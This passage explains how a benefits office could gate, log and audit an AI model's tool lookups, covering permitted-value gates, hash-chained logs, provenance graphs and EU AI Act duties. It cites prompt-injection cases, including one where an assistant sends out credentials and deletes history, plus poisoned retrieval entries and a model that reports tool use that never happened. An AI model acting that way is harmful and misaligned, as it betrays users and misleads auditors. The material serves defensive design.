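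OpenAI's search tool uses live pages by default, but developers can switch it to cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI holds. The setting only turns live access on or off, so developers cannot choose the date of the copy. An older preview version of the tool ignores the setting and always uses live pages.

### A permitted list for the benefits office

Putting these choices together gives a short list:

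| Tool | Argument | Permitted values | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup` | allowance | the 60 names in the office's register | model |
| `lookup` | figure | weekly rate, earnings limit | model |
| `lookup` | household | single, couple | model |
| `lookup` | edition | this year's table, from a checked copy | software |
| `guidance` | page | 35 numbered guidance pages | model |
| any other tool | any | none | nobody |

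A claimant who lives alone asks for the current rate of the home care allowance, and the model writes `lookup(home care, weekly rate, single)`. The gate finds the tool on the list and checks the three values. All three pass, so the software adds this year's edition, reads the table and returns 96.10.

Another claimant thinks the office underpaid her last year and asks what the rate was then. The model writes `lookup(home care, weekly rate, single, last year)`. The model is not allowed to choose the edition, so the gate rejects the call without opening any table, and the log records the rejection. The assistant should tell her that it can only give this year's rates and refer her to a member of staff.

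The gate should not silently correct the request. If it replaced last year's edition with this year's, the claimant would get 96.10 in answer to a question about last year. If the gate refuses the request and the model then answers 92.40 from its weights, the software should withhold that figure like any other sum it did not insert, even though it would be correct here.

The wording of a refusal matters too. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail*, part of a product that passes requests between applications and models, can block a forbidden call with an error or rewrite the response. In the example of a rewritten response, a user asks about the weather and the model replies that it has no real-time internet access. That reply is reasonable, but a claimant who got a similar one might conclude that the office has no record of last year's rates.

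### Rules in the prompt

The easiest place for the office to write a rule such as "use only the official rate table" is the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that this does not enforce the rule, because a model follows instructions with some probability, nobody can prove that it will follow them for every input, and the prompt produces no record of a decision to allow or refuse a call. They still recommend training models to respect such rules, since this leaves fewer bad calls for other software to stop.

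Many developers seem to rely on the prompt alone to enforce rules. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding assistants, which found that between 84% and 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. The assistants may have obeyed most of these rules, but nothing outside the model would have stopped them from breaking one.

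Models differ widely in how often they break rules. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) placed misleading instructions in text that models read during a task and counted how often they attempted a forbidden call. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 leading ones. Individual results ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The author wrote all the test cases himself, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but an office that chose a cheap model should expect to depend more on its gate.

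### The tool registry, and what three frameworks leave out

A *tool registry* is the list of tools that the surrounding software offers to the model. If the model names an unregistered tool, the software finds nothing to run. An organisation can control the registry centrally. For example, Anthropic lets administrators of Claude Code, its coding assistant, deploy a fixed set of tool servers or filter the ones that users add.

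Registries don't usually check what the model requests from a registered tool. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher cited by Shah and Kathrotia, read the public code of three agent frameworks and found that all of them restrict which tools they expose, but none checks the argument values of each call by default. Two of the frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are general kits for building applications around language models. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects models to a payments company.

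In each case, Mellafe Zuvic followed a call from the model's output to the point where the software runs it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then runs it with whatever values the model supplied. LangChain usually also checks that the values have the right form. Stripe's toolkit limits the types of action and the reach of the access key, but passes on the model's choice of amount and customer. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem on a simulated payment system by giving LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call because an attacker's account number has the same form as any other.

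The finding concerns only default settings, and developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval. He read only public code, so he could not tell what Stripe's own servers check, and he does not claim to have found a flaw that the companies must repair. The benefits office can close the gap easily, because developers can usually declare a fixed set of values for an argument, and 60 allowance names would fit in one. A fixed set works less well when the right value depends on who is asking, as it does for a claimant's record.

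### A gate outside the model

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate, called ScopeGate, that sits between the model and its tools. It contains no language model and handles each call in a fixed order:

1. It refuses any tool that the policy does not name.
2. It refuses the call if a restricted argument has a value outside its permitted set.
3. For payments, it requires an amount between zero and a ceiling.
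4. For actions that must not happen twice, it requires a key that marks the action as new.
5. It allows whatever remains. If an error occurs at any stage, it refuses.

A read-only rate table needs only the first two checks and the rule about errors. The office should tighten the second check, because ScopeGate's published procedure lets an argument through unchecked if the policy sets no permitted values for it.

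An early version of the third check refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. This let through "not a number", a special value in computing that is not greater than anything. The corrected version requires a finite amount within the range. A gate should therefore test whether a value is permitted, not whether it is forbidden, since it's easy to forget a forbidden case.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 disguised or malformed calls, such as names with invisible characters, and the gate refused all of them. He then had a language model attack the gate over 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. It made 29 forbidden attempts, none of which succeeded. The gate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. These are small numbers. If the 29 attempts were independent, the highest success rate $p$ that would still produce no successes 5% of the time is given by

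$$(1-p)^{29} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.10.$$

By the same calculation, the results for the ten legitimate calls are consistent with a wrongful refusal rate of up to about 26%. The attempts weren't really independent either, because the attacking model learned from each refusal, and whoever wrote the gate also wrote the tests. An office with 240 permitted calls can measure wrongful refusals more accurately by running all of them.

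He also requires that no part of the policy come from a language model, even if it is drafted in advance, because text that misleads the model about a call could also mislead it about the rule. Shah and Kathrotia describe a less strict system, Progent, in which a language model drafts and updates the rules, but the rules can't permit anything new without approval. That may be sensible for a programmer's assistant whose tasks change every hour. The office can export its 60 names from the register, so it has little reason to take the risk.

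### The network and the source itself

The office can also restrict its network so that the assistant's computer can contact only the server with the rate table. This restriction holds even if the model, the framework or the gate fails. But network rules normally don't check what a request is for, so they would let through a request for the wrong allowance.

A network rule also covers only the machines on that network. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that when Claude Desktop runs with an outside company's model service, a list of permitted network addresses controls which pages it can fetch. The list does not control searches, because they run on the model provider's computers. An administrator who set only this list might believe that it covered searches too.

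The source can enforce its own rules. A database account that can only read the rate table cannot change a rate or open a claimant's record, whatever the request. Surapani and colleagues say that controls close to the source are harder to bypass than controls close to the model but have less information about the task, often only which account made the request. They recommend using several controls together.

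| Where the rule sits | What it can guarantee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | nothing, though it makes bad calls rarer | any call the model makes anyway |
| Tool registry | the framework runs no unregistered tool | usually the argument values |
| Gate | every call through it has permitted values | calls that take another route |
| Network | the office's machines contact no unlisted address | the content of a request, and searches run elsewhere |
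| The source's own permissions | the account reads and changes nothing beyond its rights | usually, which question the call serves |

Each guarantee also depends on the control being built correctly. Agents in 2026 reached systems outside their intended limits, so a written list does not prove that the limits are enforced. The office should regularly try calls that ought to fail, including attempts to bypass the gate.

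### What the list costs

The most obvious drawback is that the assistant can't answer some questions. The claimant who asked about last year's rate had a good reason to want it. The office could add older tables, but then the model could choose the wrong year, and the gate couldn't check which year she meant. The office could instead ask staff to approve each unlisted request, but Adam and colleagues warn that people who face many such prompts stop paying attention to them, and Surapani and colleagues make the same point about approvals that become mechanical.

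The list also reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. The benefits office would list its own guidance, but it might not think to add tribunal decisions that found the guidance wrong, or a charity's advice on how to appeal. Claimants would then get only the office's interpretation of a disputed rule, supported by citations that are accurate but one-sided. This matters much more for eligibility than for the weekly rate, which has one official value. The office can reduce the problem by publishing the list and letting outsiders propose additions, although someone still has to decide which to accept.

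The list also needs upkeep. When the government creates or renames an allowance, the gate blocks correct requests until a clerk updates the register. Developers can save work with broader rules, such as LiteLLM's example of a rule that permits every tool whose name begins with `mcp__github_`. But if the supplier later adds a tool with a matching name, the rule permits it without anyone having decided that it should. Surapani and colleagues point out that access can remain valid after the task that justified it has ended, so someone also needs to remove old permissions regularly.

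### Errors and tampering in a permitted source

A clerk who swaps two digits could enter 69.10 instead of 96.10. Every later lookup would pass the gate and return the wrong rate. Comparing the table with last year's would catch this error, because 69.10 is a 25% fall while the correct figure is a 4% rise. The comparison wouldn't catch 96.01, so a second person would have to check the entry against the official announcement.

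Deliberate changes are harder to find by sampling. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which an attacker with access to a shared store planted entries that came up only when a question contained a particular phrase. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, so routine spot checks would have missed the planted entries. The office can protect its copy with a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from the whole file and that changes if even one character does. Before each lookup, the gate compares the file's current hash with the approved one. This detects changes made after approval, but not errors already in the file when it was approved, such as typing errors.

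Retrieved text can also contain instructions. In one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an agent followed instructions hidden in its tools' output about a quarter of the time. A rate table is fairly safe, because the software can reject anything that is not a number within a plausible range. Guidance pages contain free text, so the office should list only pages that the public cannot edit or comment on.

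### Permitted calls that combine badly

A gate that examines one call at a time can approve two calls that should not be combined. Adam and colleagues observed a case in which a user asked Claude 4.5 Haiku to set up a new project with a configuration file from an older one, and then to publish the project. Each step was acceptable on its own, but the file contained a private access key, which became public when the project was published.

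The same could happen at the benefits office if the assistant had access to claimants' records as well as a web search. It might read that a claimant has a rare illness, then put the illness and her town into a search query. OpenAI advises developers to run public searches and private lookups in separate requests. The office's list avoids the problem more simply, because both of its tools read only public material. Surapani and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which an assistant combines someone's calendar, location and email to infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. They regard this as one of the main unsolved problems in the field, and no list of permitted calls can rule it out.

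Combining lookups can also give a wrong answer. If a couple asks what they will receive, the model might look up the single rate twice and add the results to get 192.20. Both lookups are permitted and both figures are correct, but couples have a separate rate. The model worked out this total itself, so it would be blocked by the rule that holds back any sum the software did not insert.

### Two systems with curated sources

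Legal research companies have some of the most carefully curated collections of text, and have connected language models to them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, in the spring of 2024 with just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database.

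Curated sources therefore helped, but far less than some of the advertising had suggested. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, and some contained false assumptions, so lawyers in ordinary practice might have seen fewer errors. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the error rates of today's products.

The kinds of error these tools make are more likely to last. Asked about abortion law, LexisNexis's tool relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, a Supreme Court decision that the Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real decision and belongs in any legal database, but the tool treated it as current law. One of the Thomson Reuters tools, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions because it searched a narrower collection of practical guides.

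The UK government's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the pages of the government's main website, GOV.UK, is closer to the benefits office. In January 2024 the Government Digital Service published the results of its first experiment. Nearly 70% of the users who responded found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied with the experience. These percentages measure users' opinions, and a claimant who is confidently given the wrong benefit rate may well call the answer useful. The answers were less accurate than people expect of GOV.UK, and the team found a few cases in which the model had made things up.

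Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. An official source can therefore make a mistake harder to notice, since a claimant who sees the government's name beside the figure 92.40 has little reason to check it.

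## Recording each lookup

Suppose the assistant tells a claimant her weekly rate is 96.10, and three months later she complains that the office has been paying her less. An official needs to find out what the assistant told her and where it got the figure. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an AI system's actions to a person, limit those actions to what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. Contesting an answer is very difficult without a record made at the time.

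### What an entry contains

The claimant lives alone and asked about the home care allowance. A full record of the lookup, with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Recorded value | What nobody could find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 1047, on 14 May at 10:42:07 | whether the lookup came before the reply |
| Session | 8813 | which conversation the lookup belonged to |
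| Model version | model 7.2, prompt 12 | whether a fault in one version could have affected this answer |
| Permitted-list version | list 31 | whether the rules that morning allowed the call |
| Exact query | `lookup(home care, weekly rate, single)` | whether the model requested the right allowance |
| Added by software | edition: this year's | whether the model or the software chose the year |
| Decision | allowed | whether the gate ran the call or refused it |
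| Source version | rate table, copy 5, with its hash | whether a wrong figure was already in the table |
| Returned text | 96.10 | what the lookup supplied |
| Used in | reply 2, first sum of money | which statement to the claimant came from this lookup |

Some of these fields are useful only when something goes wrong. If a clerk had entered 69.10 in the morning and corrected it at noon, the returned text would show which claimants got the wrong figure. The source version would show that the mistake was in the table, so engineers wouldn't need to look for it in the lookup software.

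The gate should also record each call it refuses and the reason for the refusal. Otherwise an auditor could not tell a refused lookup from a question the model never tried to look up.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by similar elements, but add the chain of people and systems whose authority the call uses. The office can leave out this chain because anyone may ask for a published rate. If the assistant passed some questions to a second model, the log would need to record which model made each request and for whom.

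The log can hold a hash of a long guidance page instead of its text, as long as the office keeps a copy, because nobody can reconstruct a lost page from its hash. Hashing a short value saves no space and doesn't hide the value, because a program could hash all 100,000 amounts from 0.00 to 999.99 in less than a second.

The software has to record each lookup in three steps. The gate should write the request and its decision before the lookup runs, and refuse the call if it cannot write to the log. The software can record the returned text once the lookup finishes, and the "used in" field only after the model replies. Completing an old entry would look the same as tampering with it, so each later step should add a new entry that refers to number 1047. The table above combines the three entries.

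### Why the model should not write the log

Having the model report its own lookups would be simpler but less reliable, because its report would be generated text like everything else it writes. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce found that OpenAI's model o3 described tool use that had not happened, such as running code when it had no tool for doing so. Newer models may do this less often, but even a rare false report would be a serious problem, because an auditor reading only the model's account could not tell which reports were false.

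At the benefits office, the assistant could write "I have checked the official table" and then give 92.40 from memory. The software that runs the tool writes a log entry only when it handles a call, so the log would show no lookup in this case. The software can also check each reply against the log and hold back any that mentions a lookup the log doesn't contain. Better still, the software could write the sentence about checking the table instead of the assistant.

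*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, distinguishes three origins of a recorded link between two steps: the surrounding software recorded the link as it happened, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it. The survey treats declared links, which include citations and the model's written reasoning, as the weakest.

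Software can record only the calls it handles. With a commercial search tool, the office's log would contain only what the provider chose to return. This is another reason to keep the rate table on the office's own server.

### A chain that exposes changes

An official who wanted to hide the promise of 96.10 could open the log and change the figure to 92.40. A *hash chain* makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry $e_i$ gets a code $h_i$, which software calculates from the entry and the previous entry's code:

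$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

Real systems use a complicated function for $H$ and apply it to the whole entry, but a toy version can show how the chain works. It takes the returned figure without its decimal point, adds 31 times the previous code, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder. A refusal counts as 0, and the chain starts from $h_0 = 1$. For the first entry, $31 \times 1 + 9610 = 9641$, which leaves a remainder of 668.

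| Entry | Result | Original code | Code if entry 1 becomes 92.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home care, weekly rate: 96.10 | 668 | 298 |
| 2 | last year's rate: refused | 768 | 265 |
| 3 | home care, earnings limit: 151.00 | 25 | 384 |

If the official changes only the figure, anyone who recalculates the first code gets 298 instead of the 668 in the log. If he replaces that code too, the second entry no longer matches, so he has to recalculate every later code to make the log consistent again.

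This is easy for someone who controls the whole log. The rewritten chain would be consistent but would end in 384 instead of 25, so only someone who had kept the original final code could notice. The office should therefore send the latest code to an outside body, such as an ombudsman, every evening. The outside copy would also reveal whether anyone had removed entries from the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Entries written since the last code was sent would still be unprotected.

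The toy function is also weak because different entries can easily produce the same code. Changing 96.10 to 106.07 gives 668 again, so none of the later codes would change. With a modern function such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible codes, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

A hash chain also can't reveal a lookup that nobody logged, because it connects only the entries that exist. The office can check for missing entries by comparing the log with a count kept by the table's server. If the server handled 5,204 requests and the log has 5,201 permitted lookups, three are missing. This check is much stronger if different people control the two records. The chain doesn't ensure that entries are correct, either. If faulty software recorded 96.10 when the table returned 69.10, the chain would preserve the error.

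These protections seem to be uncommon. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of agent-logging systems and found no mention of signatures, tamper evidence or outside attestation, though some systems may have protections that their descriptions leave out. Without such protections, an auditor has to trust whoever keeps the log, and at the benefits office that is the organisation the claimant is complaining about.

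### Linking lookups to what followed

A chronological list of calls doesn't show how they are connected. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer asks a coding assistant to summarise recent problem reports. One report contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, sending the developer's access credentials to an outsider and deleting the project's history. The log contains only calls that look legitimate. An investigator could see that the assistant read the report and later opened the credentials file, but would have to infer that the first led to the second.

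A *provenance graph* records such connections explicitly. In the version that Wang and colleagues propose in their survey, the points of the graph are pieces of content, such as a question or a returned value, and events, such as a lookup. A typical log puts a call and its result in one entry, while the graph separates them and adds a labelled link. The answer about home care would have links like these:

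| Link | Relation | How someone establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup read copy 5 of the rate table | use | software records it |
| The lookup produced the value 96.10 | generate | software records it |
| The figure in the reply is a copy of that value | derive | software records it, because it inserted the figure |
| The choice of "home care" depended on the claimant's message | depend on | an auditor infers it, for example by changing the message and running the model again |
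| The table entry supports the sentence about her rate | support | a person or another model compares the two |

The survey has four more relations, for one step triggering another, a new version replacing an old one, two pieces of content contradicting each other, and a record becoming invalid. It leaves out time order because one step can follow another without depending on it.

Separating "derive" from "support" is useful because an answer can derive from a table entry that does not support it. If the assistant wrote "couples receive 96.10 each", the software would have copied the figure from the entry for single people, which does not support the sentence. A log that only linked the figure to its source would make the claim look supported. An entry can also support an answer that did not derive from it, as when the model states a correct rate from memory and the table happens to agree.

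The software can record the first three links with certainty, but the last two depend on judgement. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against reporting a single accuracy figure for a graph that contains both kinds. An auditor should be able to see which links the software recorded and which someone added later.

A graph's level of detail can range from a whole conversation to a single call, argument, claim or even token, and finer detail takes more work to record. For questions about rates, the office needs links for each argument and each sum of money, and the software can supply most of them. For eligibility rules, the model rewrites several guidance pages in its own words, so someone has to judge which passage supports which statement.

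Wang and colleagues list tests in 25 rows of a table, and none of the tests covers the complete chain from source to claim. This is weak evidence that no such test exists, because they found their material by following citations from 15 starting works and nobody outside the team checked their classifications. Even so, an office that buys a product with "full provenance" should ask which links in the chain it records and how.

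### Repeating a run

A good log also lets an auditor repeat parts of what happened. If the office has kept list 31, copy 5 of the table and the software that used them, an auditor can submit the logged request again. The gate should allow it and the table should return 96.10, because both steps use ordinary programs with no randomness. If either result differs, something has changed that the log did not record.

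The model's part is harder to repeat. Models usually choose each token by a random draw from their probabilities, so an auditor needs the same weights, full context, settings and sequence of random numbers. Even these may not be enough, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can depend on what else the machine is processing. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the output.

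Small differences also add up. If the model had a 95% chance of repeating each of ten steps exactly, the chance of repeating the whole run would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An office that uses a commercial model may not be able to attempt a rerun, because the provider may have withdrawn the version it used.

The auditor can still run the model several times and see how often it writes the logged request. If 19 of 20 runs request the home care rate, the request was probably typical for that question. If only two do, the claimant got an unusual answer, and other people with the same question may have received a different one.

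The same search of a live source may return something different the next day. When repeating a run, software can avoid this by giving the model the logged text instead of searching again, as long as the log or a saved copy contains that text. This fails once the model makes a request it did not make the first time, because the log has no result for it.

Replay has to start from an accurate record of the context, and someone could have altered that record too. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can tamper with an agent's saved state. The office should include a hash of the context in the chain so that an auditor can check the starting point before running the replay.

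### What the log reveals about claimants

A complete log can do harm if the wrong person reads it. The query for home care at the single rate suggests that someone lives alone and either provides care or needs it. Further lookups in the same session might point to a disability, a bereavement or a lost job. The claimant may not have typed any of this directly, and she may not know the office has a record of it.

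The easiest protection is to record less. The lookup log needs the query and the result, but not the claimant's name or her whole message. The office can give each session a random number and store the list that connects sessions to people separately, where fewer people can read it. Recording less makes some audits harder. An auditor who sees only a request for the home care rate can't tell whether the claimant had asked about a different allowance, and can't rerun the model without the full context. The office could keep the messages in a separate store and open it only for complaints and planned checks.

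Deleting personal data creates a conflict with the hash chain, since removing an entry breaks every later code. Software can avoid this by leaving the personal text out of the chain and including only a code for it,

$$c = H(r, \text{text}),$$

where $r$ is a long random number stored with the text. If the office later has to erase the text, it deletes $r$ as well. The code $c$ stays in the log and the chain remains intact. Without $r$, nobody can test guesses against the code, as they could with the plain hash of a rate. The entry then shows that a message existed at that time, but no longer what it contained.

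How long to keep the log depends mostly on how long a claimant has to dispute a decision. If she has a year to appeal and the office deletes entries after six months, the evidence may be gone when she needs it. Keeping everything for ten years would expose many more people if the log leaked. One compromise is to delete the messages early but keep the queries, results and source versions until the appeal period ends, since these records are enough to settle most disputes about a rate.

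Access rules should separate the people who write the log from those who check it. The assistant's operators need to add entries but not change them. Auditors need to read entries, and the software should record each time they do. Claimants should be able to see the entries for their own conversations so that they can check the office's account of the answer.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* systems. These include safety components in some products, as well as systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits. An assistant that only quotes published rates probably falls outside the list, but one that assesses whether a claimant qualifies might well be on it.

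According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and in use. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, who develop the systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set different ones.

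The Act is much less specific than the benefits office's table of fields. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 describes the log's purpose but doesn't specify its fields. It also doesn't explicitly prohibit altering entries. A log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 and still lack the exact query or the version of the source, so the office should treat the legal duties as a minimum.

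The phrase "under their control" could also matter, because if an outside company ran the assistant and kept its logs, the office might have few records of its own to keep. The office would then need a contract that gave it copies of the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

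Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If a benefits office introduced an eligibility assistant in 2026 and never significantly changed it, the office could therefore operate it for about four years before the Act required logs, although claimants will want to dispute its answers much sooner.

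Technical standards should eventually give more detail, but they have been delayed, which the amendment lists as one reason for the new dates. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying several parts of the Act, including Articles 12 and 26.

In the meantime, developers can use two general specifications that Wang and colleagues build on. PROV-DM, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, defines relations such as use, generation and derivation. OpenTelemetry describes a run as a series of timed operations. Neither fully covers the claims a model generates or the passages it retrieves, so the office would have to add fields for the exact query and the sentence that used the result.

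## Testing whether answers depend on the lookups

A log proves where a figure in a reply came from only if software copied the figure from the lookup into the reply. Many assistants generate the figure themselves, so an assistant can look up 96.10 and still answer from memory without using the result. If the remembered figure is also 96.10, the log and the reply look the same as if the assistant had used the lookup.

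*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) found a similar gap in AI agents that ran a chemistry simulator to answer multiple-choice questions. In 69% to 95% of the runs where the Claude and GPT agents chose the right number, that number had appeared in the output they saw. In most of the other runs, the simulator produced none of the four answer choices, and the agent picked the nearest one. A log of those runs would show a simulation followed by a right answer, even though the simulation did not supply that answer.

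To find such cases, an auditor has to change something and see whether the answer changes, because reading the log more closely won't reveal them. The auditor can switch lookups off, alter a stored value, delete an entry, or alter the passage that an answer cites.

### Switching lookups off

Zhao and colleagues tested their LMLM with 382 million weights with the database switched off. It completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the ordinary model trained on the same text. Its FactScore fell from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below the ordinary model's 14.0.

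The drop from 58.1% to 38.5% shows that the model relied on its database. It is weak evidence about how much the weights store, because a model that remembered many facts could also do worse without a database. The comparison with the ordinary model, which has to store facts in its weights, is more useful. The ordinary model scored 13.5 points higher on T-REx, so the training did keep some facts out of the weights. Even so, 38.5% without the database is a high score for a model that is supposed to look such facts up.

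Some of them probably come from *residual knowledge*, meaning facts that stay in the weights although the developers meant to keep them only in the external store. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some remains. Others are probably guesses. For example, one T-REx statement begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and the expected word is "actor". A model that had never read about Sahni could guess that within the five words it is allowed.

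Feldman and colleagues prevented lookups by subtracting 100 from the raw score of each lookup marker, so the model practically never wrote one. All the models in this table have 360 million weights:

| Training text | Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Wikipedia | Co-LMLM, lookups off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
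| mainly web pages | ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| mainly web pages | Co-LMLM, lookups off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

They conclude that their method moves factual knowledge out of the weights. The T-REx scores support this best, because the ordinary models recalled many facts from their weights and Co-LMLM recalled far fewer. On TriviaQA, the web-trained Co-LMLM also answered half as many questions correctly as its ordinary counterpart.

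The other columns are harder to interpret because the ordinary models had little knowledge to move out of the model. On PopQA, the ordinary model trained on Wikipedia scored 16.2, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, so Co-LMLM's 13.5 is barely distinguishable from it. On SimpleQA, the ordinary model got 3 of 1,000 questions right and Co-LMLM got 7.

Oddly, Co-LMLM had a higher FactScore without lookups than the ordinary models did. A model can raise its FactScore by making vaguer claims, and Co-LMLM may have done so by writing fewer names and dates, which it had learned to leave to its store. But knowledge remaining in its weights would also raise the score, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

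An auditor can correct for guessing if it's clear how often a guess succeeds. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of $g$, its score is $s = k + (1-k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

On questions with four options, $g$ is 0.25, and a score of 40% means the model knows about 20% of the answers. An open question about a benefit rate needs almost no correction for guessing. If rates lie between 50.00 and 150.00 in steps of 0.05, there are 2,001 possible figures, so a model that correctly answers 92.40 has almost certainly memorised the figure or worked it out from something it memorised.

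Closed-book tests can also miss knowledge. Co-LMLM learned to write a lookup marker wherever a fact belongs, and without the marker it may write something vague even if it has stored the fact. Besides varying the format of the questions, it may help to train a copy of the model briefly to answer half of the rates from memory, then test it on the other half. If the copy can now recite those, the model had already stored them before the extra training.

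### What larger models already know

Cai and colleagues tested much larger models on 3,869 quiz questions, many of which combine several facts, without letting them search. DeepSeek (version unspecified) gave exactly the expected answer to 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%. Both scores would probably have been higher if the researchers had not already removed 256 questions that the model directing the searches had answered without searching.

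They attribute DeepSeek's score to overlap between its training data and the test questions, and chose Qwen3-32B to write the final answers in their experiments. They believe Qwen3-32B's lower score confirms that its right answers depend on the evidence it receives. I think that is too strong, because Qwen3-32B could answer nearly one question in five from memory, and the score doesn't show what it does with the evidence on those questions.

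DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 37.24% on the same questions when it worked alone and could search. If the unspecified version was a similar model, searching hardly changed the number of correct answers, even though a log would have shown many searches. The comparison is rough because the versions may differ. Searching may also have corrected some answers while making others wrong.

Comparing the answers question by question avoids that last problem. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) tested one trained agent on the same questions about images with and without its zoom and search tools. On a set of 305 questions, the agent got 102 right with tools and 13 without. It got 94 right only with tools, 5 only without them, and 8 both ways. The agent evidently needed its tools for most of the 94, though it may have got a few right by luck. For the 8 it got right both ways, neither the log nor the test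 without tools can show whether it used what the tools returned.

### Altering a stored value

The substitution test can handle those 8 questions because it makes the source disagree with the model's memory. Researchers have studied such conflicts since at least 2021, at first by putting a false passage into the prompt. ClashEval, a test from 2024, measured how often models followed a wrong passage when their own answer was right, and how that rate varied with the size of the error and the model's confidence in its own answer.

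Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, carried out a similar test on agents that do their own searching. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a real web search tool. Before the results reached the agent, another language model rewrote them so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. One question concerned the German chancellor:

| Kind of false answer | Example | Share of final answers that used it |
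|---|---|---|
| plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| invented or implausible | "Teslan Fengrave" | 36.9% |
| right answer to a different question | 11 | 12.6% |

Yang and colleagues count each of these as a failure, because a careful agent should doubt a false search result. But the benefits office's table is the official source, and the assistant should repeat what it contains, so 68% is a poor result there.

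The results were worse on questions the models could answer without searching, where they used the plausible false answer in 56.4% of cases. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions. These models used plausible false answers about half the time overall, and in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases where they knew the right answer. An office therefore can't assume that a more capable model will follow its table more closely.

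Not all of the remaining answers came from memory, since an agent could also search again, find the altered results inconsistent, or decline to answer. An open web search also deserves less trust than an official table, and models may treat the two differently. When Yang and colleagues labelled search results as low-reliability, every model they tested used the false answers less often. An office could label its table as authoritative, but it would have to test whether that helps.

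The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their answers. Some agents questioned a false result and wrote down the correct value, then gave the user the false one without a warning. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have misjudged where the answer came from.

Other tests have found that models follow a source almost every time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models received a single document that contradicted what they had learned. Claude followed it in 99.1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 98.4% and Gemini in 97.6%, and how well they had learned the fact made little difference. The models followed the document less reliably if they had given their own answer earlier in the conversation. One reported figure for obscure facts in that situation was 84.6%.

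An assistant that gives a claimant a rate of 92.40 from memory, and looks it up only when she questions it, may defend its first answer. The auditor should therefore test conversations like this as well as single questions.

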